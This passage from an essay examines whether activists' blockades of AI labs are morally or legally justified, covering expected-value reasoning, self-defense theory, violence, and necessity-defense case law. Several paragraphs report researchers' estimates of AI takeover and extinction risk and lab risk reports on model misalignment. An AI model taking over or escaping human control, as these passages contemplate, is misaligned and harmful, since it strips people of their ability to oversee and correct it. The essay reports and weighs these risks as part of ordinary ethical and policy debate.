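| Lefkowitz | It probably falls within their right to disobey publicly. | It goes beyond a right to be heard again. |

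Stop AI's weekend blockade in February 2025 was much closer to the second Monday than to the long blockade. The group was trying to persuade people. In a post that Morgan quotes, it looked forward to a trial at which "a jury of normal people" would be asked about the threat of extinction.

Other statements are more ambiguous. The group's website says nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate". A large crowd might show legislators how many voters are worried, or it might make a lab impossible to run. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she would like people from every walk of life to use civil disobedience or a hunger strike to stand up to the billionaires and "demand" that they stop building technologies that could destroy people's lives. A demand can be part of an argument, but the 2024 plan to keep returning to OpenAI's gate looks more like an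 attempt to wear the company down. Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025, so the group's statements may not reflect what he intended at Anthropic in November 2026.

Stop AI could remove much of the doubt by announcing what it would do if voters seriously considered a permanent ban and rejected it. If its members would then go back to legal protest, they could fairly describe their blockades as pleas to the majority. The organizer's promise to keep returning suggests they wouldn't, but the organizer made it before any legislature had considered such a ban.

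## If the duty holds, can the stakes outweigh it?

Members of Stop AI might refuse to promise to stop breaking the law if voters rejected a ban. They could accept that a fair vote binds them and still say that preventing everyone's death matters more. They would then reject premise 4 of the democratic objection, which includes the claim that nothing outweighs the duty to obey.

The duty to obey the law is sometimes easy to outweigh. Suppose Nina sees a child struggling in a lake. She breaks the padlock on a private boathouse, takes a rowing boat and rescues him. She should probably offer to pay for the padlock, but almost nobody would say she ought to have obeyed the law.

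An activist might argue that her own case is similar:

1. AI may soon kill everyone, and nobody would be left to put things right.
2. Chaining a door for an hour is a minor offense that injures nobody.
3. People may commit a minor offense if that is what it takes to save lives.

Therefore she may chain the door.

All three premises are plausible. The police ended the February 2025 blockade by cutting a chain, and the court gave Kaufmyn 14 days. If Singer, Waldron or Christiano is right, she also wronged her fellow citizens, but it would be hard to argue that this wrong is as serious as the loss of a life. Still, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the activist has yet to show that her chain would save anybody, whereas Nina's boat reached the child.

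### How large do researchers think the risk is?

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reported.

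Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board (not the philosopher Thomas Christiano), said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He later put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his figures don't estimate the chance that everyone would, so they can't be compared directly with Hubinger's.

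Other researchers expect slower progress. In a debate described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. They agreed that even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

Assessments of existing models are much less alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The evaluation group METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's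 early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A second review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the low rating for misalignment mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards.

These ratings don't contradict the warnings, because the risk may be low today and much higher later. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Hubinger himself calls the risk from existing models "low" but fears what later systems will be able to do.

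Hubinger's 10% isn't a frequency calculated from past cases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Critics also suspect the labs of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. But Stop AI has made a much bolder claim. One of its press releases put the probability that AI at or above human level would cause extinction at more than 99%, because nobody can prove such a system safe. The organizer who wrote *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* admitted that this was "a reasoning leap". Most people would eat at a new restaurant even though nobody can prove that it will never poison its customers, so a lack of proof that something is safe doesn't make harm nearly certain.

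An activist doesn't need to put the risk from AI at 99% to reasonably fear it. Few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and the head of alignment science at Anthropic puts the risk from AI higher than 10%.

### What does one blockade change?

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Comparing those deaths with an hour's delay in an office lobby may not be enough to show that the activist should escalate the protest.

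But chaining the door doesn't eliminate the risk, so the protester can't cite the full 800 million to justify it. She can count only the amount by which her action reduces the risk. Similarly, Nina could justify taking the boat only by the difference it made to the child in the lake, not by the number of children who drown every year.

Suppose the blockade lowers the risk by one in a billion, from 10% to 9.9999999%. The number of expected lives it saves is then:

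8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

It would also save 8 expected lives if the initial risk were only 1%. So the activist gains less than she might think from convincing people that Hubinger is right. A larger risk may leave more room for improvement, but we can't infer from its size how much a chain on a door would reduce it.

Saving eight lives would be more than enough to outweigh a trespass, since most people would forgive Nina for trespassing to save one. The activist therefore only has to believe that her blockade very slightly raises the chance that the world is saved, not that it will probably save the world.

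The direction is the problem. Suppose the blockade irritates a senator who was about to support an AI bill, and the risk rises by one in a billion. It then costs 8 expected lives. If it might help or backfire by the same amount, the result depends on which is more likely:

| Chance that it helps | Chance that it backfires | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.6 |
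| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | −1.6 |
| 0% | 100% | −8 |

The enormous stakes don't help the activist choose between these rows, because they multiply the harm of a backlash and the benefit of a success by the same factor. If ten times as many lives were at stake, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large, but none would change sign.

She also has to compare the blockade with a legal picket on the sidewalk. If the picket would have saved 6 expected lives and the blockade would save 8, the blockade adds only 2. Those 2 have to outweigh any extra risk of backlash from breaking the law.

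Even when the expected-value calculation favors breaking the law, it may justify too much. An activist who is late for a rally might calculate that her presence will lower the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, and take a stranger's car to get there. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight expected lives, which outweigh the inconvenience to the car's owner. Almost nobody would accept this excuse, most likely because she has no grounds for saying one in a billion instead of one in a trillion, or for saying that the risk will fall at all, whereas Nina could see the child and the boat.

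### Do disruptive protests help their cause?

Research on climate protest offers some evidence about backlash. Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, used two surveys and two survey experiments in Germany to compare ordinary demonstrations with confrontational tactics such as blockades and symbolic attacks on art. People who learned about demonstrations felt more sympathy for the movement than a control group did. Blockades and art attacks reduced sympathy, particularly among left-leaning people, the movement's natural supporters. Neither kind of protest changed support for the movement's policies.

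An earlier experiment suggests much the same. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, asked about 1,700 people in Germany to read a made-up news report about a climate protest near the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. In one version the protesters gathered in a park, and in the others they blocked the street next to it. Readers thought worse of the protesters' actions when the protesters blocked the street, but supported their demands about as much either way. The researchers recruited volunteers online, so Germans in general might react differently.

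People seem able to dislike a protester without turning against her cause, which is mildly good news for the blockaders. But if blockades don't win support for a policy, they have to do good in some other way, such as putting a neglected subject in the news, which they may do. That could matter more for AI than for climate change, which most Germans had heard about long before the road blockades. Blocking a lab's door also holds up people who work for the company, whereas a road blockade holds up drivers who may have nothing to do with the dispute. Joly and colleagues suspect that such drivers look like hostages, which makes it hard for protesters to win sympathy.

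But chaining a door isn't always a good way to get attention. Before Kaufmyn's trial, about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference outside City Hall, and only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came. Her jail sentence attracted more coverage. Coxon's resignation post, which broke no law, got more than 110 million views on X within days, according to Axios.

No survey could detect a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of extinction. The German studies measure opinion over a short period, and a few people who quit their jobs to work on AI safety might matter more than the average respondent. The evidence doesn't show that blockades do harm on balance, but it gives the activist little reason to be confident that she is in the upper half of the table.

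### What if everyone may act on their own sum?

Waldron's objection to telling everyone to do what is right applies equally to telling everyone to save the most lives, because people also disagree about which actions would do that. If the activist may act on her own estimate, everyone else may act on theirs. A proceduralist can therefore object to her lawbreaking without showing that she has miscalculated.

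Suppose Victor's daughter has an incurable disease, and he thinks AI will find treatments for it and many others. He estimates that a new model will eventually save 1,000 lives a day. A government inspector is due to approve the model on Monday morning, but Victor thinks the inspection is pointless. He blocks the inspector's door so that the lab can release the model without waiting for her. He calculates that bringing the release forward by 45 minutes will save about 31 people.

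Victor reasons in the same way as the activist, and he may be just as sincere. She will say that he has ignored the danger, and he will reply that she has ignored the sick. If they both act, the result will depend on who has the better equipment. A duty to obey that lapsed whenever somebody thought the stakes were high would be useless in most political disputes, because the people who care most about them usually think the stakes are high.

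This reply is incomplete, though. If the duty is pro tanto, a person must sometimes be allowed to judge for herself that something outweighs it. Nina acted without a vote because she had no time to hold one, and anyone standing next to her would have seen the same child.

A harder case lies between Nina's and Victor's. Suppose an engineer finds that a dam will burst tonight. She shows her measurements to the town council, but they laugh at her because the dam has stood for fifty years. She climbs a fence and opens a valve to lower the water. If her measurements are good, most people would think she did the right thing. She seems justified because her evidence is good, other engineers could check it, and opening the valve will work. Victor can offer nothing comparable. The proceduralist should therefore allow some people to act on their own judgment, but needs a test for when that judgment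 is good enough.

### Blocking the doors of abortion clinics

Operation Rescue is a harder test for the AI activist than Victor is. If its members were right that they were stopping mass killing, their argument from the stakes would be stronger than hers. Suppose a blockade closes a clinic for a day and one woman who had an appointment never makes another. The blockaders would say they had saved a particular life, and they wouldn't have to multiply a tiny probability by the population of the world. They could also say the killing was due to happen that morning rather than sometime in the next decade.

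Neither sincerity nor the number of lives they believe to be at stake distinguishes AI protesters who break the law from anti-abortion activists who do. According to Techdirt, Guido Reichstadter, who chained OpenAI's door, climbed a bridge in Washington in June 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. He would presumably not accept that someone may lock a clinic because she sincerely believes the people inside are killing children, so he has particular reason to want another test.

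A clinic blockade may keep a woman from medical care she urgently needs, while a blockade of an AI company's office makes an engineer lose a morning's work. This difference makes the AI blockade easier to justify to anyone who hasn't already taken a side. But Operation Rescue would answer that a life matters more than a delayed appointment, so the difference alone won't settle its argument with the AI protesters.

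The cases differ more clearly in how much evidence could change people's minds. People who disagree about abortion may agree on every medical fact about a fetus and still disagree about whether it has the same right to life as a child. The AI activist is mostly making a prediction, and some people would change their minds about the risk if researchers learned how to identify a model's goals by examining its internals. Like the engineer at the dam, she can ask people to check her claim, but only the engineer can give them a measurement that would settle the matter before it is too late.

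She can also point to people inside the industry who share her concern, whereas doctors who perform abortions don't generally think that they are killing children. Hubinger works for Anthropic, and his colleague Samuel Marks said that the company's more senior employees tended to be more concerned. When people who would profit from a technology say that it might kill everyone, their opinion is stronger evidence than the same opinion from a stranger. It shows that the activist isn't relying on a private revelation, though it doesn't prove that they are right.

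She could therefore offer a rule that she would be willing to apply to others: nobody may break even a minor law to prevent a disaster unless well-informed people, including some of her opponents, take the danger seriously. The rule would exclude Operation Rescue and many cranks. But it might not exclude Victor, since many AI researchers also expect AI to speed up medicine.

The experts' agreement that AI is dangerous also doesn't extend to blocking doorways. Coxon responded to the danger by resigning, and Hubinger said that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from thieves. Knowing how a neural network learns doesn't make someone an expert on how senators react when protesters block a doorway. The engineer at the dam knew both that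 the water was dangerous and that the valve would lower it. The activist has expert support for the claim that AI is dangerous, but not for the claim that blocking a doorway would reduce the danger.

### Is a blockade defense of others?

At the press conference on the steps of City Hall, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He urged people to take nonviolent direct action immediately. If a man points a gun at a stranger, a bystander who knocks it out of his hand is defending the stranger. She isn't calculating expected lives, and she doesn't need the majority's approval.

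In *When All Else Fails* (2018), which he summarizes in Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people may defend themselves and others against government officials on the same terms as against anybody else. He calls this the moral parity thesis. Most people think it is much harder to justify resisting an official than a private citizen who does the same thing, a view Brennan calls the special immunity thesis and rejects. For example, if someone may smash the window of a kidnapper's car to free the victim, she may also do so when the kidnapper works for the government.

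OpenAI is a private company, so an activist needs only Brennan's more general claim that people's rights don't "disappear by political fiat". If a lab really were attacking everyone, a law permitting the attack wouldn't oblige anyone to stand aside.

*When All Else Fails*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, raises the worry that the moral parity thesis is close to a disguised tautology. Whenever someone names a feature that protects governments from resistance, Brennan can imagine a private group with the same feature. If the group seems protected too, he can say this only confirms parity. Marta's apartment building is such a group. Her neighbors weren't officials, but they had decided about the boiler by a fair vote, which gave them a complaint against her padlock. Someone can therefore accept moral parity and still think fair votes create duties.

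In another review, *When All Else Fails*, Sepe thinks that Brennan underestimates what happens when people disagree about who needs defending. In his example, a bystander sees an officer using force on a man, thinks it is unjust, and attacks the officer. A second bystander thinks the first is in the wrong and attacks her. Something similar could happen at a lab if Victor dragged the activist away from the door because he thought she was holding up a cure. Sepe also cites Thomas Christiano and says that people would have little or no need to resist a government that treated everyone with equal respect. That argument is more convincing for a bad tax, which voters can repeal, than for extinction.

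Brennan permits defensive action only under certain conditions. He says a defender must reasonably believe that her action is necessary to protect someone from an aggressor who is about to inflict severe injury. She can't use violence if a peaceful method would be just as effective, and the harm she does must be proportionate to the harm she prevents.

Krueger's gunman is a slightly misleading comparison because the labs aren't trying to kill anyone. They are more like a man in a crowded elevator who is about to press one of ten unmarked buttons. Nine of them will make everybody there rich, and the tenth will set off a bomb. He means well and will probably hurt nobody, but any passenger is entitled to grab his wrist, because a 10% risk to people who never agreed to it is easily large enough to justify some kind of defense.

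The passenger may grab the man's wrist because he is about to press a button. If she had heard that he planned to take the elevator next spring, she should have called the police. But imminence also depends on whether there will be a better chance to prevent the harm later. A prisoner who learns that his captor will poison him on Friday may break a window and escape on Monday if that is the only night the guard sleeps.

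By this standard, the blockade of February 2025 came too soon. Kaufmyn spoke of a risk within one to three years, and nothing suggests that blocking an empty office on a Saturday morning was anyone's last chance to prevent it. The protesters at Anthropic in November 2026 had a better case, because Paul Christiano had just said in Toronto that there was "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", and Congress can easily spend that long on a single bill. Even so, Anthropic and METR thought that the risk from that July's models was low, and a new Congress was about to meet. Lawful methods were still worth using, though the danger was close enough to make people impatient with them.

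Necessity is a bigger obstacle. The passenger who grabs the man's wrist stops him from pressing the button, but a chain on OpenAI's front door doesn't stop OpenAI from training a model, because the computers are in data centers elsewhere and many of the engineers can work from home. Even if one lab did close for a month, its competitors would carry on. Constantin reports that Paul Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If he is right, persuading the engineers might be more useful than locking them out.

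Proportionality is the easiest condition to meet. If a blockade prevented everyone's death, complaining about the lost work would be absurd. An hour's inconvenience would be proportionate even if the blockade had only a fairly small chance of success. But the activist can't count saving humanity as a benefit if her blockade doesn't reduce the danger.

By Brennan's own distinction, what the blockaders did is better described as civil disobedience than as defense. Someone acting in defense tries to stop a particular wrong as it happens and doesn't care whether anyone is persuaded. The blockaders wanted publicity, a trial and a ban. Krueger's comparison explains why they were in such a hurry, but it doesn't make their action defensive. A blockade that shut down every frontier lab would look much more like defense. But it would also take the decision away from everyone else, so the activist would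 need far better evidence than an estimate that her fellow citizens have good reason to question.

### Why the argument doesn't extend to violence

Someone might take Krueger's comparison more literally than he did. People may shoot a gunman to save his hostage, and Brennan thinks they may sometimes use deadly force even against police officers. If AI developers are holding a gun to everyone's head, attacking them may seem permissible too.

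A bystander who stops a gunman saves the hostage, but injuring an engineer at an AI lab would leave the danger as great as before, because her colleagues would finish her work. The case for stopping the gunman therefore doesn't justify attacking the engineer. Brennan himself says that violence is rarely a good way to fix a systematic problem, and he doesn't recommend it as a way to change laws.

An attacker's mistake would also do far more harm than the activist's. If she is wrong about AI, OpenAI has lost a little time and she has lost the price of a chain, whereas an attacker who is wrong has hurt or killed someone for nothing. He would be inflicting harm that is certain for a benefit that he can't measure and that may not exist.

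Violence is also much more likely than a peaceful blockade to cause a backlash. Studies of peaceful blockades have produced conflicting results, but Joly and colleagues report that researchers generally agree that violence damages a movement's reputation and reduces support for its demands. An attack on a lab would give legislators a strong reason to discuss lab security instead of superintelligence.

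Anyone who would let AI activists use violence on the strength of their own estimates would have to explain why anti-abortion activists couldn't do the same. In 2009 one of them murdered George Tiller, a doctor in Kansas, and said he had done it to protect unborn children. He was sure of his cause and believed he was preventing far more deaths than he caused.

The case for the blockade also depended on the offense being minor. Nina may break a padlock to save a child partly because breaking a padlock does little harm. Hurting people is far more serious, and the rule against it would bind activists even if no legislature had ever passed it.

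## How have courts answered protesters who plead a greater danger?

If a prosecutor charged Nina with breaking the boathouse padlock, she could plead necessity, and any sensible jury would acquit her. Protesters have made the same plea after breaking the law to oppose nuclear missiles, abortion, foreign wars and factory farming. Appeal judges have usually rejected it, often because the protesters could have tried to change the policy lawfully, a reason close to the democratic objection.

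### What a defendant must show in California

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), which concerned an animal rights activist, lists six requirements. A defendant must offer evidence that:

1. she was trying to prevent a significant evil;
2. she had no adequate legal way to do so;
3. she didn't put people in worse danger by breaking the law;
4. she sincerely believed that she had to break it;
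5. her belief was reasonable; and
6. she hadn't done much to cause the emergency herself.

If she has no real evidence for one of these, the judge may refuse to tell the jury about the defense.

Kaufmyn could offer some argument on most of the requirements of the defense. Senior AI researchers share her fear, which helps her show that there was an evil to prevent and that her belief in it was reasonable. She seems to have been sincere. Chaining an empty office endangered hardly anyone, and she hadn't built the technology she was protesting.

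The democratic argument applies to the second requirement. If voting, lobbying and speaking from the sidewalk are adequate alternatives, hardly anyone in a working democracy can break the law to change a policy and call it necessary. Chaining the door could help mainly by getting people's attention, and speaking from the sidewalk was another, quieter way to do that, though Kaufmyn might not accept it as an alternative.

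Californian judges don't always count political action as an alternative to breaking the law. In *In re Eichorn* (1998), the appeal judges said a homeless man who had broken a local ban on sleeping in parks was entitled to a necessity defense, because he needed sleep and had nowhere else to go. He could have asked the city council to repeal the ban, but he would still have had to sleep somewhere that night. The judges in *In re Weller* (1985) were less sympathetic to people who had trespassed at a plant that made nuclear missiles, because they hadn't shown that they lacked an adequate alternative. Unlike sleeping in the park, which met the man's need directly, trespassing at the plant could make people safer only by persuading someone else to act.

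### Lobbying Congress as a permanent alternative

On 4 December 1989, thirty people went into a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona. They chanted "keep America's tax dollars out of El Salvador", splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet, and ignored several orders to leave. Gregory Schoon and two other protesters later told a judge that they had acted to prevent more bloodshed in El Salvador. The judge accepted that their motives were entirely humanitarian but refused to consider this as a defense.

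Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Boochever (1991) upheld that refusal in *United States v. Schoon*. He ruled that nobody can plead necessity for indirect civil disobedience, though he could have ruled only that these three defendants had failed the usual test.

Boochever argued that a lawful policy isn't itself a harm that a court can recognize. He noted that nobody had shown that officials adopted the El Salvador policy improperly or that the protesters had been shut out of the democratic process. A proceduralist would ask about both points. A prisoner who runs from a burning cell saves himself by running, but Boochever argued that obstructing a tax office doesn't stop a killing in El Salvador, because Congress would first have to change its mind.

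His remaining argument was that lobbying Congress is always a legal alternative, however unlikely it is to work, because Congress can always change a policy. In an earlier case, a man named Dorrell had trespassed on an air force base to protest against the MX missile and said that lobbying was futile. The judges compared him to "many whose passionate beliefs are rejected by the will of the majority". On this view, protesters who fail to persuade the majority still had a legal way to try.

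Boochever allowed that direct disobedience might sometimes qualify, and he defined it more broadly than usual. Suppose a city council orders workers to put a suspected carcinogen into the drinking water immediately. In his view, people who block the delivery are acting directly, even if they have no objection to the law against blocking roads. An AI activist who compared a lab's door to the delivery truck would have a weaker case, because stopping the truck keeps the carcinogen out of the water, while chaining OpenAI's office kept no dangerous system away from anybody. A blockade that physically prevented the release of a particular model would be a better match.

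The ruling also fits AI protest imperfectly because Schoon was protesting a government policy, while Kaufmyn feared what a company might build and Congress had hardly any policy on superintelligence for her to oppose. It would be odd for a court to tell her that human extinction isn't a harm it can recognize. Boochever's argument about lobbying still applies, because Congress could ban superintelligence. But his ruling doesn't bind California's courts, where Kaufmyn stood trial, and the judges in *Hsiung* and *Weller* looked at the evidence in each case.

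### An abortion clinic and an egg farm

In *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California appeal court refused the necessity defense to a demonstrator who had committed crimes outside an abortion clinic. As the California Court of Appeal summarizes the case, the defense was unavailable because abortion was a protected right. Since the law did not treat what he wanted to prevent as an evil that could excuse a crime, the judges didn't need to ask whether he could have lobbied someone instead.

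AI activists are in a better position than abortion protesters were, because building superintelligence is legal but isn't a protected right, as abortion was. California's SB 53 even treats catastrophic risk from AI as something companies must manage. But having state policy on their side may not be enough, as the animal rights activist Wayne Hsiung found.

In May 2018, Hsiung, a co-founder of the group Direct Action Everywhere, and several hundred others went to Sunrise Farms, a Sonoma County egg producer with about 800,000 hens. They entered barns, filmed the birds and carried several away. Hsiung brought a law professor's written opinion that this was legal. After a second protest, at a duck farm in 2019, a jury convicted him of two kinds of trespass and of conspiracy.

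The California Court of Appeal agreed with Hsiung that animal cruelty is against California public policy, but held that this didn't entitle him to enforce the policy himself on someone else's farm. It also found no emergency. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian, trained volunteers and timed the protests to coincide with an annual conference. Hsiung had repeatedly complained to the police and prosecutors, who did nothing. But there was no evidence that he had made a sworn complaint to a magistrate, who could have ordered a search of the farm.

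Stop AI also planned its blockades, so the same reasoning would probably defeat its members' defense. That reasoning is weaker as a moral argument, because if the engineer had discovered on Monday that the dam would burst on Friday, she would have been foolish not to plan. Christopher Berry, a lawyer who supported Hsiung's appeal, says in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) that ongoing cruelty is still an emergency. Still, people who have time to train volunteers usually have time to try the remaining lawful options, and Hsiung seems to have missed one.

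Activists who have tried those options can point to *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), in which a prisoner said she had escaped to avoid a sexual attack by other inmates. The court allowed a limited necessity defense if, among other things, there had been no time to complain or "a history of futile complaints" had made complaining pointless, and the prisoner reported to the authorities as soon as she was safe. An activist could say that her warnings to legislators were also futile. But the prisoner faced a specific attack in the immediate future and could escape it by climbing the fence, whereas blocking a lab's door doesn't take anyone out of danger.

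### "Lawful democratic means" in England

The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *R v Jones* (2006). Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, protesters had broken into British military sites, and some had damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers at an air base. They relied mainly on a statute that lets people use reasonable force to prevent a crime, and said the crime they were trying to prevent was a war of aggression. The judges decided that aggression was not a crime under English domestic law.

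Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, argued more generally that what counts as reasonable depends on whether people live in a functioning state, where they can take legal disputes to court and political disputes to the democratic process. If they do, he thought, even an honest and reasonable fear of a wrong doesn't justify committing crimes to prevent it. His argument is closer to Waldron's than to Boochever's, because he cared more about who should settle such disputes than about whether lobbying might work. He also described a kind of bargain in which protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept their penalties, and the authorities respond with restraint.

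An English judge found in May 2025 that four climate activists had broken that bargain. They had planned to cut through the fence at Manchester Airport and glue themselves to a taxiway during the summer holidays, but police stopped them on the way. In *R v Daniel Knorr, Indigo Rumbelow, Margaret Reid, Ellah Ward*, the judge, MacAdam (2025), told them they had meant to "force the government to act" because they were dissatisfied with "lawful democratic means", and sent all four to prison.

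These were sentencing remarks, so MacAdam was deciding how much to blame the activists, not whether they had a defense. The judge declined to comment on the merits of their cause, but accepted that acting on strongly held beliefs made them less culpable. MacAdam still contrasted them with people in the "long and honourable tradition" of civil disobedience, who admit breaking the law and accept the punishment. The four had pleaded not guilty and told the jury that the disruption would be minor, a claim the judge called plainly dishonest.

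Like the airport group, Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and wanted publicity, but she was otherwise much closer to the tradition MacAdam had in mind. She sat in front of the chained door until the police came, while the airport group used burner phones and set their messages to delete after an hour. MacAdam seems too quick to treat a contested trial as a way to avoid the consequences, since even Rawls lets protesters contest the charge. Lying about the plan is a much better reason to doubt their good faith.

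### What happened to Kaufmyn's plea?

Before the trial, Mishaan subpoenaed Sam Altman to support the necessity defense, but a court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. As her trial began, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to reissue it, and that it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to testify if the judge allowed the defense. The court's decision to quash the subpoena therefore doesn't seem to have settled whether she could plead necessity.

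Altman's testimony would probably have helped with only part of the defense. Kaufmyn liked to quote his remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". If he had repeated it under oath, jurors might have found it easier to believe that the evil was significant and her fear reasonable. But the remark would not have shown that she had no alternative to chaining his door.

The jury did hear Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testify as an expert witness. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that after his testimony the guilty verdicts surprised her and made her "disappointed in humans". The Israeli news site ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reported that jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they weighed the necessity defense. But the San Francisco District Attorney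 didn't mention necessity when announcing the verdict, and Gazetteer SF didn't report a ruling on it. It is not publicly known how Judge Begert ruled, or whether he told the jurors they could acquit her on the ground of necessity.

Russell's testimony doesn't settle the question, because the jury could have heard it for another reason. On 30 April 2026, about six weeks before the district attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction, the appeal judges in Hsiung's case overturned two of his three convictions. They held that necessity didn't justify his trespass, but that the trial court should have let him tell the jury he honestly thought it did. That mistaken belief could show that he lacked the intent required for conspiracy or for trespassing to interfere with a business. Prosecutors had charged Kaufmyn with the same business trespass offense, so Begert may have admitted Russell's testimony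 because it was relevant to what she believed.

California's attorney general objected that the decision made a defendant's "own moral code" a defense, according to Roemer. Waldron would share the worry, since people's moral codes differ. But the defense requires a mistake about the law. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that a defendant must have believed in good faith that necessity made the trespass legal. An activist who knows that the law forbids her protest but thinks it right has made no such mistake. The attorney general and Hsiung's lawyers both asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

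### From the verdict to the moral duty

Judges have reasons to refuse the necessity defense that have nothing to do with whether a protester acted wrongly. Boochever worried that judges would have to decide questions the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. He also thought that trials would take longer, that protesters would use them for publicity, and that the defense might become distorted for people in real emergencies, such as someone fleeing a fire. These may be good reasons to keep missile policy out of a trespass trial, but a judge can act on them without thinking badly of the protester.

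In *Weller*, Judge Clinton White wrote that history may come to see many unlawful acts as justified, but that people can decide this only "from a distance", and that until then protesters must be prepared to bear the consequences. Lambek (1987) argues in *Necessity and International Law* that courts violate peace activists' constitutional rights when they bar the necessity defense and exclude the evidence for it. Whether or not he is right about the Constitution, jurors can't judge whether a protester's reasons were good enough if they never hear them.

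Boochever's claim that lobbying is always an alternative is also false if taken literally. Suppose a lab will switch on a system at noon tomorrow, every competent engineer agrees that it will kill everyone, and Congress is away until Monday. An activist could stop it by climbing a fence and cutting the power. Writing to her senator would be legal, but it wouldn't save anyone. Boochever himself says that nobody would expect a prisoner in a burning jail to wait in his cell in case someone came to save him.

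He could answer that cutting the power is direct action, like stopping the carcinogen. This is a good answer, and it makes the rule more plausible for ordinary protests. A protest that works only by persuading legislators can't succeed unless they still have time to act. So an activist who says it is too late for Congress to act also gives up the best reason for her sit-in.

A lawful protest might take three years to get Congress's attention, while an illegal one might take three months. If the danger were a year away, the lawful protest would be available but too slow. Boochever ignores whether an available alternative is adequate because he doesn't consider how likely lobbying is to succeed, but someone deciding what she morally ought to do has to consider that likelihood.

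Kaufmyn could make this argument, but the evidence for it is mixed. Connor Leahy, who briefs lawmakers for the advocacy group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that most people he talked to in Congress hadn't heard about the danger and were often very concerned once they had. This suggests that lawful persuasion had been slow but could still work. After the verdict, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

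Her conviction is therefore little evidence of whether she had a moral duty to stay on the sidewalk. If the jurors never got to consider necessity, they decided only that she had done what the law forbids, most of which she admitted. If they did consider it, they may have agreed with Russell about extinction and convicted her because she could have moved a few feet, since jurors don't give reasons for a guilty verdict. An acquittal wouldn't have shown that she acted rightly either, just as acquittal by a sympathetic jury wouldn't make it right to blockade an abortion clinic.

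The rulings make a moral difference to later protests, at least if Waldron is right that people need courts to settle which exceptions the law allows. In February 2025, Kaufmyn could say she was asking a court whether fear of extinction excused a trespass. By November 2026, the protesters in Anthropic's doorway had a fairly clear answer from *Hsiung* that a planned trespass was not an emergency, unless the California Supreme Court decided otherwise. They could still have argued that the judges were wrong, but it would have been harder for them to say they were only asking a court to settle the question.
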